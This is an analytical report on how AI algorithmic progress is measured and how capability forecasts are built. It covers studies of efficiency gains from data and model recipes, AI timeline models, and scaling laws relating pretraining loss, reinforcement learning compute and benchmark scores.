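The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but not strong. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the tested range. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference in exponents by 25%, the two main changes still account for most of the gain, but they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow that difference. They could also test only published methods. If a developer has found a private method with a steeper slope, it might look unremarkable in an experiment of this size even if it leaked.

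### Separating data from model design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments on training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from 2025. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on much more of the web, with text selected for quality by a trained classifier.

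Losses can't be compared fairly between models trained on different datasets, so Patel and Han used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in model recipes over six years reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in scores.

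Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times as much gain from data, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. But efficiency gains multiply, so a logarithmic scale is more informative. On that scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. The combined gain is 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year.

This is good evidence about small models, but it may not carry over to frontier ones. Small models benefit more from careful selection of text because they have little capacity, while large models need so much text that aggressive filtering would mean training on the same material many times. Patel and Han also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure of much architecture research, whose main value was to stop very large runs from becoming unstable or impossibly slow. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would miss most of that benefit.

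The size of the data effect is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the creators of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which frontier developers use widely. Those developers publish neither their recipes nor their datasets, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment with them.

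*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025. The table compares it with the other estimates.

| Source | Basis | Efficiency gain per year | Gain after three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments with public recipes and data | 1.9 times | 7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 times | 9 times |
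| Ho and colleagues | Statistics on 231 published models | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 20 times (6 to 256) |
| Amodei | Guess by a developer's chief executive | 4 times | 64 times |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 1,000 times (8 to 125,000) |

The experiments give the lowest figures. Private methods, post-training and mistaken compute estimates could each explain why the figures based on judgement are higher, but outsiders don't have the data to tell which of them does. Epoch AI itself finds its figure of tenfold a year hard to reconcile with history, because it would imply a roughly millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs.

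### A measurement that developers could publish

A developer can measure its own efficiency gain much more directly, because it has last year's scaling curve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. According to the 2025 curve, matching the new model with 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency has improved by a factor of about 3.3.

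That figure includes any benefit the new methods get from the larger budget. To exclude that benefit, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5. Compounded over three years, the first measurement gives a 37-fold gain and the second gives a 16-fold gain.

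Davidson guesses that developers compare their methods every few months. Compute budgets grow little in that time, so scale dependence would inflate the developers' figures much less than it inflates a comparison with a ten-year-old LSTM. This is plausible, but only the companies can confirm it, and Davidson asks them to publish the data. They could do this without revealing their actual compute. Both results are ratios, so a chart with a normalised compute axis, like the one in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, would be enough.

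### How timeline models use the estimate

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. In the model, the growth rate of efficiency varies with human and AI labour, the compute available for experiments and how well researchers choose those experiments, and further gains become harder to find.

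The model also needs a target for the effective compute required to build an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecasters originally set this target by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. By August 2026 they had added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

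Tying the target to a trend over time makes the forecast less sensitive to efficiency than it first appears. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that the time horizon doubles every four months. Suppose that the target is ten doublings away, and ignore any speed-up from AI researchers:

| Past annual growth in compute and efficiency | Effective compute needed | Time if both trends continue | Time if compute stops growing |
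|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times and 2 times | 1,000 times | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 4 times and 3 times | 4,000 times | 3.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 4 times and 10 times | 220,000 times | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| Flat and 12 times | 4,000 times | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |

A higher estimate of past efficiency growth raises both the target and the projected speed of progress toward it, so the two effects cancel while compute and efficiency continue on their current trends. Once growth in compute slows, the higher estimate changes the projected date of reaching the target by years.

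When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its forecast for a "superhuman coder" under median assumptions moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of the delay. About two more years came from a smaller projected effect of AI automating research, partly because the new model includes diminishing returns. Treating experiment compute as a separate input added another year, and updated parameter estimates explain the rest. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties.

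Efficiency estimates matter even more for the question of whether AI systems could improve themselves at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. Many models of this use the ratio

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

and predict acceleration if r is above 1. If research inputs quadruple every year, a threefold annual efficiency gain gives r = ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79, and progress gradually slows. A tenfold gain gives 1.66, and progress accelerates. Both rates are within Epoch AI's interval. Scale dependence lowers r, because part of the measured gain came from larger training runs that a fixed stock of chips would not allow.

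In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward by a year or more because of a single estimate. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect this in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The case for changing the forecast so much would be much weaker at the lower end of METR's range. Outsiders also can't check how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs, because they don't know how much compute Anthropic used.

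## Forecasting capabilities when post-training data are missing

A scaling law for pretraining loss predicts how well a base model will guess the next token, but not what the finished model will be able to do. Forecasting that also requires knowing how loss relates to test scores, which depends on the training data, the test and the post-training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that earn a reward, has weakened this relationship most.

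When post-training data are missing, outsiders can forecast capabilities by fitting curves to public test scores. This works fairly well for models similar to those already released, but it can't show how long the gains from reinforcement learning will continue.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Meta's researchers successfully forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge by first predicting its loss on the correct answers, then converting that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They fitted the curve to both the small runs and the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute.

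The intermediate step helps because accuracy on a multiple-choice test stays near the guessing rate for weak models, while their loss already improves. But the S-shape also makes some forecasts much harder than others. Suppose that accuracy on a test with four choices follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^((loss − 0.8)/0.1))

An accurate forecast for a benchmark where the model scores near the maximum is weak evidence for the method, because errors in predicted loss have little effect on accuracy there. If the predicted loss is 0.50 and the true loss is 0.45, the accuracy forecast is off by only about one point. With the same error at a higher loss, 0.80 predicted and 0.75 true, the forecast accuracy is 62% and the actual accuracy is 72%. Meta also showed its result for just one benchmark.

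On a wider range of tests, the link is often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of small language models. For 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and in a straight line once the researchers had transformed the loss. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- scores got worse as loss improved
- scores rose and fell
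- scores were too noisy to extrapolate
- scores showed no trend
- scores jumped suddenly after little progress

The 39% is not the success rate of Meta's method. Meta used an S-shaped curve, which can describe a sudden jump but is hard to fit before the jump has begun. Meta also measured loss on the test's answers, whereas this study used loss on general text.

The text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion about which training dataset is better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a question-answering test. Which dataset seemed to give better scores at a given loss depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or computer code. This is a problem for predicting general abilities from OpenAI's loss curve, which was measured on the company's own code.

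The trend also depends on how the test is set up. Of ten tasks that appeared in two studies, three showed clearly different trends. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, possibly because the studies offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

There is also evidence that the link between pretraining loss and capabilities can be strong. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in scale, architecture or tokenizer. A developer that keeps its data fixed can therefore learn a lot about capabilities from loss. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the data stayed fixed, and better data have probably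 been a major source of progress in pretraining.

### Equal loss, different scores

Post-training can change a model's scores without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan demonstrated this in December 2026 by comparing OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores below come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the same scores.

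| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 140 |

Only losses from the same company are comparable. Epoch AI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Anthropic's index uses the same scale, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is slightly larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

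From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. A forecaster extrapolating from only these two models would expect o3, whose loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, to score less than one point higher than GPT-4o, but it scored 22 points higher.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This is a reasonable summary for models that receive at least ordinary post-training. Forecasters can therefore use loss to estimate a model's minimum capabilities, but the version a company eventually sells can be far more capable.

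The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use more compute on each question. Part of the 22 points comes from that extra output, and the scores alone don't show how much. Scores at several fixed output lengths would help separate the two effects. The index is also Anthropic's own, and Kaplan used it to argue against a limit based on loss, so an independent recalculation would be valuable.

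### Breaks in the loss curve and in the indexes

The loss curve and the capability indexes sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, described the progress best. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. They arrived in 2024, when OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat.

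In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) showed a corresponding change in trend. This is surprising because base-model loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence, according to Techkoll's summary of METR's note of 5 December.

METR hypothesizes that OpenAI's gains came mainly from better use of long outputs before 2026 and from pretraining afterwards. Both indexes allow long answers, so either kind of progress can raise the score. For example, if OpenAI's index score rose by 15 points a year throughout, 3 of those points might have come from pretraining and 12 from better use of output before 2026, with the proportions reversed afterwards. The trend in loss would then break sharply in 2026, while the index would keep rising at the same rate.

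This could be tested with an index that gave every model the same short limit on output. If METR is right, the index should show a break in 2026 and less of the earlier acceleration. There is a hint of this in Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration with reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks, but warns that it had only about a year of earlier data.

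An index can also miss a break if its tests have become too easy or too noisy. METR describes the method for the MCI in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast as before in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with the company's research. nostalgebraist asks why the cause isn't simply that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

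The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. A gain from adopting a new training method may happen once, whereas AI that speeds up research could keep accelerating progress. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast relies largely on the second explanation. If Anthropic's reinforcement-learning compute jumped in late 2025, that would support nostalgebraist's explanation, but it could not account for all of the progress. Anthropic's base models were also improving, since their pretraining loss fell between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview.

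### What is public about scaling reinforcement learning

The most detailed public study comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They describe progress with this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

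R is the share of attempts that solve a held-out problem, and R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured R on 1,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

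When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extrapolated to 100,000, the curve closely matched the continued run. An extrapolation from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours also succeeded for a larger mixture-of-experts model.

These results are encouraging, but the tests are much easier than a typical pretraining forecast. They extrapolate by a factor of two or three, whereas Meta's pretraining forecast for Llama 3 extrapolated by a factor of 3,800. They also predict the rest of a run that has already started, not the result of training a larger model.

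The test is also easier when the run is already close to its ceiling. With illustrative values of R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours, R would be 0.58 after 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.59 after 100,000. A forecast of no further progress would be almost as accurate as one from the fitted curve. The gain of about 0.01 is also smaller than the ±0.02 error margin that Khatri and colleagues give for A, based on three repeated runs.

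The ceiling, A, depends on the training recipe. In one experiment, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, although they slowed progress at first. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings. An outsider who knows how much reinforcement learning a company did, but not which recipe it used, therefore can't predict the result from a published curve.

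The curve also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. The larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, but the study has no formula that includes model size. Khatri and colleagues leave for future work a law that covers pretraining compute, model size and training data together. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies the narrower question of how best to use a compute budget for sampling attempts.

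The measured success rate is also an imperfect measure of useful ability. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, the success rate on held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving. Even an accurate forecast of the success rate could therefore lead to a wrong forecast of capability.

Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

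Such increases can't continue for long. If a developer starts with reinforcement-learning compute at 3.75% of pretraining compute and keeps pretraining compute fixed, one tenfold increase raises reinforcement learning to 27% of total compute. A second raises it to 79% and multiplies total compute by about 3.5. After that, reinforcement-learning compute can grow only slightly faster than the developer's total compute budget.

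A forecaster therefore needs to know what share of its training compute each developer already spends on post-training. The score on Anthropic's index rose by 6.5 points from o1 to o3. If another tenfold increase in post-training compute added the same number of points, a company at 4% could gain them with little extra compute, while a company at 80% would need almost ten times its present total. This estimate is very rough because it comes from one pair of models, which may also differ in other ways.

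If a developer doesn't disclose its post-training compute, outsiders would have to estimate it from the number of tokens that the model generated in training. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes about 6N, for a total of 8N, where N is the number of active parameters. However, developers discard some of the generated attempts, and outsiders can't tell how many from released weights.

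Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly fills this gap with a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures. Company-wide shares could show whether reinforcement learning is taking up more of the compute budget, but a forecaster would still need the share for a particular model to explain that model's scores.

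### Laws fitted across public models

Another method relates compute directly to the scores of finished models, without using loss. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the public Open LLM Leaderboard, and tested more than 2,000 open-weight models themselves. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that a model can reach with good post-training, given its base model's pretraining compute.

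They defined that score as the 98th percentile, the level that 98% of models with similar compute stay below. The curve is S-shaped:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score, and L is the greatest possible gain. The fitting method weights a model's distance above the curve 49 times as heavily as the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

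Using the single best model instead would have been risky. One modified version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. Such an outlier may come from training on the test questions. The best score also tends to rise simply because more people submit models.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves hold over time by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods between 2024 and March 2025, fitting the curves to one period and checking them on the next. On average, the share of new models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. The S-curve's fitting penalty was about a fifth lower than the flat line's, although even a perfect curve would have some penalty.

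The curves were stable for four of the six benchmarks, but not for difficult mathematics problems or, to a lesser extent, instruction following. In one range of compute, 17.5% of the new models exceeded the mathematics curve, when only 2% should have. The table compares mathematics with MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge.

| Estimated attainable score | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
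| 10^24 FLOP of pretraining | 56% | 54% |
| 13 billion parameters, earliest models | 15% | 3% |
| 13 billion parameters, latest models | 52% | 94% |

The last two rows hold the number of parameters fixed but not the compute, so some of the improvement may come from longer pretraining. Even so, post-training clearly matters more for mathematics than for knowledge. Base models were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Forecasters can therefore trust a compute-based curve more for knowledge than for the abilities that developers are improving with reinforcement learning.

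The test over time also covered only the range of compute found in both periods, so it shows that a curve can remain accurate for newer models of familiar size, but not that it can predict a model larger than any in the data. The leaderboard models used at most about 10^25 FLOP, less than the largest training runs. Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-curve to closed models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but included only models whose compute they considered known. In the same Epoch AI data, scores on two mathematics tests did not visibly improve with more compute.

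#### Inputs that still depend on disclosure

Thousands of results can depend on very few compute figures. The leaderboard includes 633 models built on Llama 3 8B, and they all share one estimate of pretraining compute. That estimate is reliable because Meta disclosed the parameter and token counts. If Meta had withheld the token count and outsiders had guessed a third of the true value, the compute estimate for all 633 models would have been too low by about half an order of magnitude, and testing more of them would not have revealed the error.

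| Input | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Anyone with enough hardware can measure them | Customers can measure them for released models |
| Release date | Public | Public, but internal models may be well ahead |
| Pretraining compute | 6ND, if the developer states the number of tokens | Usually an outside estimate |
| Post-training compute | Known for some models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Depends on the developer |

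The method by Zhang and colleagues leaves out post-training. Two models built on the same base have the same position on the compute axis, even if one had a hundred times as much reinforcement learning. The curve reflects whatever post-training was common when people built the models. If a closed developer has much better post-training, its models will be above the curve, but no one can tell how far above without testing them.

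Forecasters can use release dates instead of compute estimates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well AI agents will perform. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human comparisons of models, and then use it to predict the score.

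Forecasters can extrapolate a trend in capabilities over time without cooperation from developers, but they can't use it to predict what would happen if compute grew more slowly or the gains from reinforcement learning ran out. The trend itself is also uncertain. Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by how well they predicted later models, and several that bend upwards did well on individual measures, so the data were not enough to determine how fast progress was accelerating.
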